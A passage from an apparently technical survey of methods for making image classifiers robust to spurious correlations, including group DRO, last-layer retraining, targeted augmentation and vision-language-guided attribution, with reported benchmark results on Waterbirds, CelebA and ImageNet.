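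Their experiments on two image and two text datasets fit this account. When they used only a weak penalty on large weights and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling. Subsampling can help even when it discards 95% of the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a proof of this benefit for widest-margin linear classifiers on data with heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group contains more of these extremes than a small one and can pull the boundary out of place, so equal group sizes can lower the worst-group error.

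### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks, instead minimises the loss on whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

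For a classifier that recognises only the background, the loss that counts is therefore the high one on waterbirds on land. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts it gradually. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, then an image from that group, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
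3. Update the network with the gradient of the loss on that image, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and an example from the waterbird-on-land group has a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to 0.289 and the others fall to 0.237. Groups with high losses gain weight until their losses come down.

Group DRO is also less effective if the network memorises its training images. With default settings, it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was 76.9%. Standard training scored 60.0%, and on CelebA both methods scored 41.1%. A strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised group DRO to 84.6% on Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered standard training to 21.3%, because it reduces how well a network can fit the data, and standard training then loses accuracy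 on the smallest groups.

Accuracy also drops more from training to test images in small groups. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO, 88.0% for reweighting and 63.7% for standard training.

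The group labels need not be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender tag with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant tags, such as smiling, for a total of 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender tag and 37.8% for standard training.

### Finding the minority images without group labels

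Subsampling by group, reweighting by group and group DRO all need a group label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided this by using a first network's mistakes as a rough guide to the groups. They train that network in the standard way but stop early, before it can memorise the exceptions. The training images that it misclassifies form the error set *E*. A second network then minimises

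$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

where $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ sets how many times each image in the error set counts.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up only 19.1% of the error set, which implies a total of about 257 images. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ = 20, for example, those 257 images would count as about 5,100, slightly more than all the other images together.

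According to Liu and colleagues' figures, about half of the error set was waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right answer. The first network probably misclassified them because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Even so, leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

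Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% for their method and 72.6% for standard training. Idrissi and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they tuned every method equally hard. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method, ran each five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. The table gives the worst-group accuracies of the chosen settings on test images.

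| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Subsampling by class | No | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

On Waterbirds, the best method beat standard training by less than 4 points, and Just Train Twice made no difference. Much of the benefit in earlier papers may therefore have come from choosing good settings, which requires group labels on the validation images. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. When Liu and colleagues did the same, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds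 fell to 62.5%. Methods described as working without group labels often still use them to choose settings.

Tuning on Waterbirds is also unusually easy because Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the validation set evenly between the two backgrounds. They warn that a validation set with the same imbalance as the training data would make choosing settings harder and noisier.

Researchers are still trying to do without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) infers the groups from the data and compares its method with others that use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses datasets in which some class labels are also wrong. Such errors particularly harm Just Train Twice, because a correct prediction on a mislabelled image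 looks like a mistake, and the second network is then trained with extra weight on the wrong label.

### Core features in the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson provide the most direct evidence that networks learn the core feature anyway. They trained ordinary networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

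| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised 94% of the birds when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to process the bird and the background almost separately and add the results in its last layer.

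This suggests a cheap remedy, which they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). After standard training, they discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network, which turns each image into a list of features *z* (2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50). They then fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set *B* with equally many images from every group:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

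Here $y_i$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, *w* holds the new weights and *b* is a constant. The penalty on the absolute values of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, which matters because *B* has only about 500 images. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It also raised a badly tuned network from 24.1% to 88.0%. These results used held-out images with group labels both to train the last layer and for tuning. When DFR trained the last layer on balanced subsets of the training images instead, it scored 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA.

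In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the main training and used them only to refit the last layer. Accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 31.9% to 89.9%, so the features were nearly as good as those of a network trained on every group. *HSFM* (2026) likewise assumes that the decision rule built on the features is often at fault.

On Waterbirds, however, much of the networks' knowledge about birds comes from earlier training on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. DFR reached 88.7% with features trained only on ImageNet, but only 53.9% when Kirichenko and colleagues skipped ImageNet and started from random weights. They attribute this drop to the small size of Waterbirds. On the much larger CelebA, the same change lowered the score by only about 3 points. The claim that standard training learns core features is therefore better supported for large datasets,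 or for objects that resemble those in earlier training data.

A model can also fail to learn a core feature when a spurious feature is much easier to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and used the vehicle as the label. Refitting the last layer could recover the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them.

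### Doubts about the last layer

A new last layer can change the weight on each feature but cannot split a feature into parts. Suppose a feature $z$ responds equally to the bird ($x_1$) and the water ($x_2$), so that $z = x_1 + x_2$. Giving it a weight $w$ produces $wx_1 + wx_2$, so setting $w$ to zero to remove the water's contribution also removes the bird's.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found such mixed features in a network trained on the ISIC skin photographs. DFR kept one feature that responded to the lesion when no coloured patch was present, but to the patch when there was one. It kept this feature even though it removed many irrelevant ones by setting 96% of the last-layer weights to zero. The evidence is a set of activation maps for selected images, and Le and colleagues caution that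 such maps may be inaccurate.

Their accuracy figures also raise doubts. On Waterbirds they reproduced the gain, from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land. The results on the skin photographs were mixed:

| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancerous, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Non-cancerous, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Cancerous, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancerous, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

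Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one on which standard training did worst, and report that accuracy on it rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. After retraining, accuracy is lowest on non-cancerous images without a patch, at 77.7%, so by the usual definition the worst-group gain is 13 points rather than 21. Part of the change seems to come from the model predicting cancer more often.

No real cancerous image in this dataset has a patch, so the fourth group consists of cancerous images with patches pasted on. A network with standard training did equally well on cancerous images with and without pasted patches, which suggests these patches did not affect it as real ones do. If so, the balanced set was a poor guide to what the network had to unlearn.

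Balancing group sizes still leaves open which images to include in each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects small training subsets and tests them on Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Matching the mix of groups in the paper's own selection raised this to 63.7%, still below that selection's score. With group sizes fixed, choosing easy images gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%. These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that swapping images within groups hardly mattered, although they swapped images only in the error set and kept the full training set.

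### When a group is empty

Balancing changes how much existing images count, so it cannot help a group that has no images. In the Waterbirds-100 training set, bird and background always match, so two of the four groups are empty. Subsampling to the smallest group would keep 4 × 0 = 0 images, the reweighting factor $n/(m\,n_g)$ would divide by zero for the empty groups, and group DRO would have no loss to compute for them.

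Ignoring the empty groups leaves two, which are the two classes. A classifier that recognises only the background can reach zero loss on both, so neither reweighting nor group DRO penalises it. Just Train Twice doesn't help either, because any mistakes the first network makes are on birds whose background matches.

DFR can use features from a network that never saw the missing groups, but someone has to collect or make images of those groups to refit the last layer. Human guidance doesn't need them, since the boxes that Rao and colleagues used on Waterbirds-100 were all on birds with matching backgrounds. Another alternative is to train vision-language models further. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds-100 with this approach, without minority-group annotations.

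### Asking people what else might vary

Group labels require someone to name the spurious feature in advance. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) avoids this by combining robust training with human annotation. Annotators describe, in their own words, an unmeasured variable that the dataset does not record but that could change how the input relates to the label. In the paper's example, a model that predicts heart disease from obesity may fail on smokers, who are often underweight but have a high risk. A doctor could note that a thin patient with heart disease may smoke.

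Training then guards against changes in how common such circumstances are:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}^{\alpha}_{x,c}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid x,c\big]\Big]$$

*Q* is any part of the training distribution that makes up at least a share α of it and is defined using only *x* and *c*. The model must do well even on the *Q* where it performs worst. If *Q* could also depend on *y*, the worst *Q* would just be a collection of the model's errors, including those due to chance.

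Few examples share the same input and description, so the method converts each description into a vector and spreads losses between similar examples. Only losses above a threshold then count, which focuses training on groups of similar examples where the model does badly. The trained model uses only the input *x*, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 4,000 handwritten digits, of which about 10% were upside down and another 10% partly erased. Crowdworkers saw each image with its label and answered "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" without being told which transformations to expect. On test images that were all upside down, the method was 48% accurate, compared with 43% for standard training and 52% when the true transformations replaced the workers' answers. When the researchers shuffled the annotations among the images, accuracy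 fell to 42%, so the gain came from the content of the annotations rather than from the change in the training objective.

The second test used records of police stops in New York, with 80% of the training data from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn. The model predicted whether a stop in Brooklyn led to an arrest. Crowdworkers read a description of each stop and its outcome, then suggested reasons for the outcome. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, and shuffled annotations again gave no gain. Both tests used logistic regression, so they do not show how well the method would work for a deep network that can memorise its training images.

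The crowdworkers did not have to guess the location. Adding the words of their answers to the police observations raised the accuracy of predicting where a stop took place from 61.3% to 64.8%, but adding only the arrest outcome raised it to 65.9%. The workers had seen that outcome, so some of the location information in their answers may have come from it.

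## The case for changing the training images instead

Balancing cannot help a group that has no images, but developers can make the missing images. If they cut a waterbird out of its photograph and paste it onto a forest, they get a waterbird on land, even if the original training set has none. With enough such images of both classes, the background no longer helps a network tell the classes apart. Training on altered copies of images is called data augmentation, and it works with the ordinary loss. Developers don't have to compute an attribution map, decide whether to trust it, or choose the strength of a penalty.

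Generic augmentation alters training images in the same way for any dataset, while targeted augmentation changes a feature that someone believes to be spurious. A more recent approach uses image generators to edit or create images that break a specified correlation.

### Generic augmentation

Common generic alterations include cropping, flipping, shifting colours and erasing a random patch. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. These alterations are easy to apply because they require no knowledge of the task, but for the same reason they rarely break a spurious correlation. For example, flipping a photograph of a duck on a lake does not separate the duck from the water.

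CutMix may even strengthen the correlation. If it covers a quarter of a waterbird photograph with part of a landbird photograph, the label becomes 75% waterbird and 25% landbird, even if the pasted part shows only trees. Training then encourages the network to treat trees as evidence of a landbird.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed the two minority groups from the Waterbirds training set and trained networks on the rest. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with only flips and crops, and 15.9% when they added mixup, CutMix and colour changes. Validation accuracy was about the same in both cases, so the extra alterations had not made the task too hard to learn. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these alterations made the networks rely more on backgrounds, but they did not test this.

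Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) report more favourable results in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. Some generic augmentations improved performance on images from wildlife cameras and hospitals absent from the training data, though by less than targeted ones. Their simulations suggest that when data are scarce, generic augmentation helps by stopping a model from memorising individual images, which does not depend on breaking a spurious correlation.

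### Swapping backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer propose AutoBackSwap, a targeted augmentation. It starts from 287 Waterbirds images in which each cell of a 16 × 16 grid is labeled as bird or background. A second network learns from these labels to separate the bird from the background in all the training images, and an image generator fills the hole the bird leaves. During training, the program pastes random birds onto random backgrounds.

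Nobody has to label the backgrounds as land or water. The program picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. Without the minority groups, every landbird image has a land background and every waterbird image has a water background, so each bird is equally likely to be placed on either.

On the training set without minority groups, AutoBackSwap reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. The next best method scored 79.1%, even though it used exact outlines of the birds in every training image. Cruder ways of filling in the background, such as scrambled pixels or the image's average colour, lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Accuracy hardly changed when the cells marked as bird included some background, but fell sharply when they left out parts of the bird, probably because those parts then stayed in the background images.

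Swapping backgrounds at random can remove useful evidence, because the background is often not entirely spurious. In the wildlife photographs that Gao and colleagues used, the exact arrangement of trees in front of a camera is spurious, but the habitat is informative. An elephant is more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest, which helps when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

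Gao and colleagues analysed this problem in a linear model with unlimited images per camera. Let *D* be the number of cameras in the training data and *p* the number of features that vary between cameras, with *D* smaller than *p*. The expected extra error on new cameras, compared with the best possible model, is

$$\text{all varying features randomised: } C \qquad\qquad \text{no augmentation: at least } C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

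Here *C* depends on how useful the reliable features are and how much they vary between cameras. With 100 cameras and the 505 varying features used in the simulations, the lower limit without augmentation is 0.80*C*. Generic augmentation leaves that limit unchanged. Randomising every varying feature is worse, because the error stays at *C* however many cameras one adds. If the augmentation randomises only the spurious features, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *D*)/*D* once there are enough cameras.

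The experiments partly support the linear analysis. On photographs from new cameras, a network trained without augmentation had an average F1 of 30.2% across species. Pasting animals onto any background raised this to 34.7%, and using only backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species raised it to 36.5%. Preserving the habitat therefore helped, but indiscriminate swapping was still better than no augmentation, so the linear analysis appears to underestimate its value.

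Gao and colleagues obtained their largest gain on tissue slides, where stain colour differs between hospitals and is unrelated to cancer. Randomly varying that colour gave 90.5% accuracy at a new hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. The advantage was much smaller when they started from CLIP, a large vision-language model, with accuracy rising only from 96.0% to 97.1%.

Background swapping and colour variation rely on much the same knowledge as human guidance, because someone has to know that stain colour is irrelevant and that habitat matters. Swapping also requires masks. Developers could use the 287 labelled bird images for an attribution penalty instead.

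### Edited and generated images

Cutting and pasting does not work for a feature such as gender in photographs of faces. A text-guided image editor can change such features on instruction, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of what to change. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, a program keeps the keywords that make the class more likely than usual, then selects the one whose presence or absence most reduces uncertainty about the class (the highest mutual information). On Waterbirds it selected "water" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds.

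The editor then makes two new images from each original, one that changes the spurious feature but keeps the class, and one that does the reverse. Seo and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with no minority images in the training set. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, while accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 95.1% to 91.5%. They trained their networks from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining.

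Little of the gain from editing the training images comes from having more data. The average of the two accuracies was 58.4% with standard training and 74.9% with the edited images, and it was still 74.1% when Seo and colleagues cut the enlarged dataset back to its original size. Generating new images from captions gave only 62.0%. Seo and colleagues say editing works better because it preserves details that captions omit, such as pose and camera angle.

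The keyword statistics cannot separate core features from spurious ones. "Webbed feet" could score as highly as "water", and the procedure excludes only keywords that name the class itself, so a person may still have to check the selected keywords.

Image editors can also introduce new errors. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors rely on correlations in their own training data, so a minor edit can cause other changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) mentions generators that change hair colour and gender together, which would preserve the correlation the edit was meant to break.

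*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured how often edits fail. A vision-language model checked each edited image before training. At most 0.3% of accepted edits damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% changed the type of background. On the full Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with standard training, 80.0% with generated edits, and 93.5% with exact edits composed from the original birds and landscapes. On CelebA, where the editor had to change gender, generated edits gave no improvement.

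An edit that changes the core feature but keeps the old label does more harm. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature, using edits that swapped only the background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the accepted edits had a bird of the wrong class.

A person can do the checking instead. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), a generator alters an image to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, who can be a person or another model, judges whether the core feature has changed. For example, the generator might turn a blond woman into a blond man, after which the classifier no longer predicts "blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, and the program adds the new image to the training set with its original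 label. The teacher needs to know what blond hair looks like but does not need a list of spurious features in advance.

### Salient ImageNet and Core Risk Minimization

Core Risk Minimization (CoRM) is the clearest example of overlap between augmentation and human guidance. It adds random noise everywhere except the core region, so it needs a mask for every image it alters. Drawing a million masks by hand would be impractical. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people judge a network's features instead of individual images.

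They took an ImageNet network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because the features in such a network tend to match things that people can recognise. The procedure had three steps:

1. For each class, a program selected the five features, out of 2,048, that contributed most to predicting it. A feature's contribution is its average activation multiplied by its weight in the last layer.
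2. Crowdworkers saw the five images that activated a feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, next to a definition and examples of the class. They decided whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and the majority determined whether it counted as core or spurious.
3. The feature's activation maps on other images of the class then served as masks.

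In this first version, workers judged 1,160 features from 232 classes and found 160 to be spurious. The judgements supplied masks for 52,521 images.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and more than a million images. Workers classified 4,370 features as core and 630 as spurious. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious. In a further study, workers checked whether the maps for each feature highlighted the same thing across a wider sample of images. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones. Because they judged each feature from a sample of images, individual masks can still be wrong.

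CoRM uses the core masks in this objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+z\odot(1-c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The mask *c* is 1 at core pixels and 0 elsewhere, and *z* is random noise of strength σ. The core region stays intact, and the network must give the right label despite the noise around it. This is a form of perturbation training, and Singla and colleagues note that worst-case changes could replace the random noise. Setting *c* to 1 everywhere restores standard training for images without a mask. A moderate σ leaves some context visible, which can be useful. For example, a flame may be spurious for the class "matchstick", but it is good evidence when its glare hides the match.

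To measure reliance on core features, they define core accuracy as accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy as accuracy with noise inside it. A model that tolerates noise well will score highly on both, so the difference between them is hard to compare across models. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) corrects for this:

$$\text{RCS}=\frac{A_{\text{core}}-A_{\text{spurious}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{A_{\text{core}}+A_{\text{spurious}}}{2}$$

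The denominator is the largest difference possible for a model with average accuracy $\bar a$. For example, if core accuracy is 52.0% and spurious accuracy is 12.1%, the difference is 0.399, the largest possible difference is 0.641, and RCS is 0.62.

Singla and colleagues tested 42 existing models and found that ordinary accuracy predicted core accuracy poorly. Two of the networks differed by 0.37 points in ordinary accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. They then trained new networks by adding noise outside the core region, penalizing gradients there, or doing both. The table gives averages over four runs, and "clean" means accuracy on unaltered images.

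| Training method | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.633 |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.759 |

The combination raised core accuracy by nearly 12 points without lowering clean accuracy. Part of that gain arises because the core accuracy test adds the same kind of noise to the same kind of region as the training did. The gradient penalty alone, which never exposed the network to noise, raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points, not much more than the spread between runs. The experiment included no distribution shift other than the noise, so it did not test how the networks would perform on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds.

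### Several spurious features at once

Targeted augmentation breaks only the correlations that someone has thought of. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, examined what happens to the remaining correlations. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. Each picture has two spurious features, an urban or country background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each feature matches the car's type in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25%.

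The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the training mix of groups when one or both features are mismatched. CF+F is a targeted augmentation that uses masks to fill in either the object or its surroundings. Group DRO appears once with labels for the background alone and once with labels for both features.

| Training method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
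|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix nearly tripled the accuracy drop caused by a mismatched background. Group DRO with background labels reduced reliance on the background but more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by a mismatched object. The evidence against targeted augmentation is much weaker. CF+F, a targeted method, eliminated the drop from mismatched objects and increased the drop from mismatched backgrounds by only 0.7 points. It also did far better than standard training when both were mismatched.

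Li and colleagues also discovered a spurious feature in ImageNet itself, a watermark in Chinese characters on many training photographs of cartons. They made a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar watermark to every validation image, and the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and by 36 points after training with altered textures or backgrounds. Li and colleagues interpret the larger gain as a sign that this training strengthened the shortcut, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the extra 6 points represent three images.

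Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, uses one augmentation for each known spurious feature. Training a single classifier on all the augmented images can backfire, since altering an image's texture may make its watermark stand out more. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate last layer on each type of augmented image, on top of shared features. Another small classifier estimates which type of alteration a new image most resembles and weights the last layers' predictions accordingly. On ImageNet, this reduced the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 6.2 points. It also reduced the losses from changed textures and backgrounds, and ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The method needs no group labels, but someone must name each type of spurious feature and design an augmentation for it.

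How several spurious features interact is still partly unknown, as *MiMu* (2025) acknowledges in presenting another method for handling them. Alavi derived an exact rule for a linear model. Each feature has a strength *s* = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training images in which it agrees with the label. Augmentation removes the features it covers. The model classifies an image with an intact core feature correctly when

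$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{matching}} s_j-\sum_{\text{mismatched}} s_j>0$$

where the sums run over the spurious features that augmentation does not cover.

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 80% of training images (*s* = 1.39), and the background and the object each agree in 90% (*s* = 2.20). An image with only the object mismatched scores 1.39 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 1.39, so the model classifies it correctly. Augmenting the background removes its +2.20 contribution, which lowers the score to −0.81, and the model gets the image wrong. For an image with both features mismatched, the same change raises the score from −3.01 to −0.81. Accuracy therefore falls for the first group even though the lowest score rises. In this model, augmenting another spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy.

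Alavi found the same pattern on the Waterbirds images with watermarks. Augmenting only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where the watermark alone was mismatched, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Augmenting both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

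## The case for letting vision-language models supply the guidance

Attribution penalties and background swaps both need masks, which a person usually has to draw one image at a time. Describing what matters in words takes much less work, since "the bird" applies to every image in Waterbirds. A vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, can find the bird in each image and produce the mask. On this view, people should state what matters once per class, or once for the whole task, and let a model make the masks.

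### From a phrase to a map

Petryk and colleagues built an early version around CLIP and called it GALS, for "Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification". CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Its makers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. On Waterbirds, GALS works as follows:

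1. A person writes two phrases, "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird".
2. For each training image, CLIP computes how similar the image is to each phrase, and Grad-CAM maps the regions that raise this similarity. The program averages the two maps and scales the values to lie between 0 and 1.
3. A ResNet-50 then trains on the usual labels, with a penalty on its input gradients wherever the CLIP map is low.

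With $A_{ip}$ as the value of the CLIP map at pixel *p* of image *i*, and *m* images in a batch, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{p}\left|(1-A_{ip})\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial x_{ip}}\right|$$

This is a softer form of Ross and colleagues' penalty, because the map can take any value between 0 and 1. A gradient of 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty at a pixel where the map is 0.9, and 1.8 where it is 0.1.

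The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on Waterbirds-100, where bird and background always match in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP used directly as the classifier | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| New last layer on CLIP's image features | 56.9% | 32.2% |
| Standard training | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% |

CLIP was poor at telling landbirds from waterbirds, but its maps still improved another network. Guidance only requires finding the bird, which is easier than classifying it. The gain on ordinary Waterbirds is about 3 points, only a little more than the spread between runs (about 2 points). The 22-point gain on Waterbirds-100 far exceeds the spread there (4 to 7 points). However, Petryk and colleagues, unlike Rao and colleagues, chose their settings on validation images with balanced backgrounds, although the other methods had the same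 advantage.

Changing the phrases changed what the network learned. When they named a landscape or a nature scene and the task was to recognise the background, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. GALS also raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2% on photographs of meat dishes with no single known spurious feature.

The method depends on CLIP locating the right object. Petryk and colleagues show images where CLIP's map missed the bird or the meat, and the guided network also relied on the wrong regions in those images.

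### Fine-tuning a finished model

GALS applies its penalty throughout training, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) instead corrects models that are already trained, with a short round of fine-tuning on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The method, RobustViT, is for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention weights to control how much information passes between patches. Its attribution maps combine those weights with gradients.

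The loss has three terms. A background term pushes attribution outside the object towards 0, and a foreground term pushes attribution on the object towards 1. The background term has nearly seven times the weight of the foreground term, partly so that the model can still concentrate on some parts of the object. The third term rewards the model for becoming more confident in the class it already predicts. Without it, one of the two models tested lost 3.7 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

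Chefer and colleagues compared human-drawn outlines with outlines from TokenCut, a program that separates the main object from its surroundings without using text or human masks. They tested seven models on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ordinary ImageNet models tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. On average, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 5.8 points with human outlines and 6.1 with automatic ones, and accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 5.0 points with either. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.8 points with human outlines and 0.5 with automatic ones.

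Careful drawing by people therefore had no measurable benefit here. But TokenCut works only if the label describes the main object. For example, it could outline a knee in an X-ray but not identify which signs of disease in the knee matter.

### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

An object outline treats a bird's beak and its plain back as equally relevant. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, keep the RobustViT procedure but replace the outline with a mask of named parts and properties, which they call concepts. The method has five steps:

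1. For each class, the language model GPT-4o-mini proposes concepts that distinguish it, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a phrase names, searches for each concept in 30 images of the class. Concepts that it finds in fewer than 15% of the images are dropped. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes.
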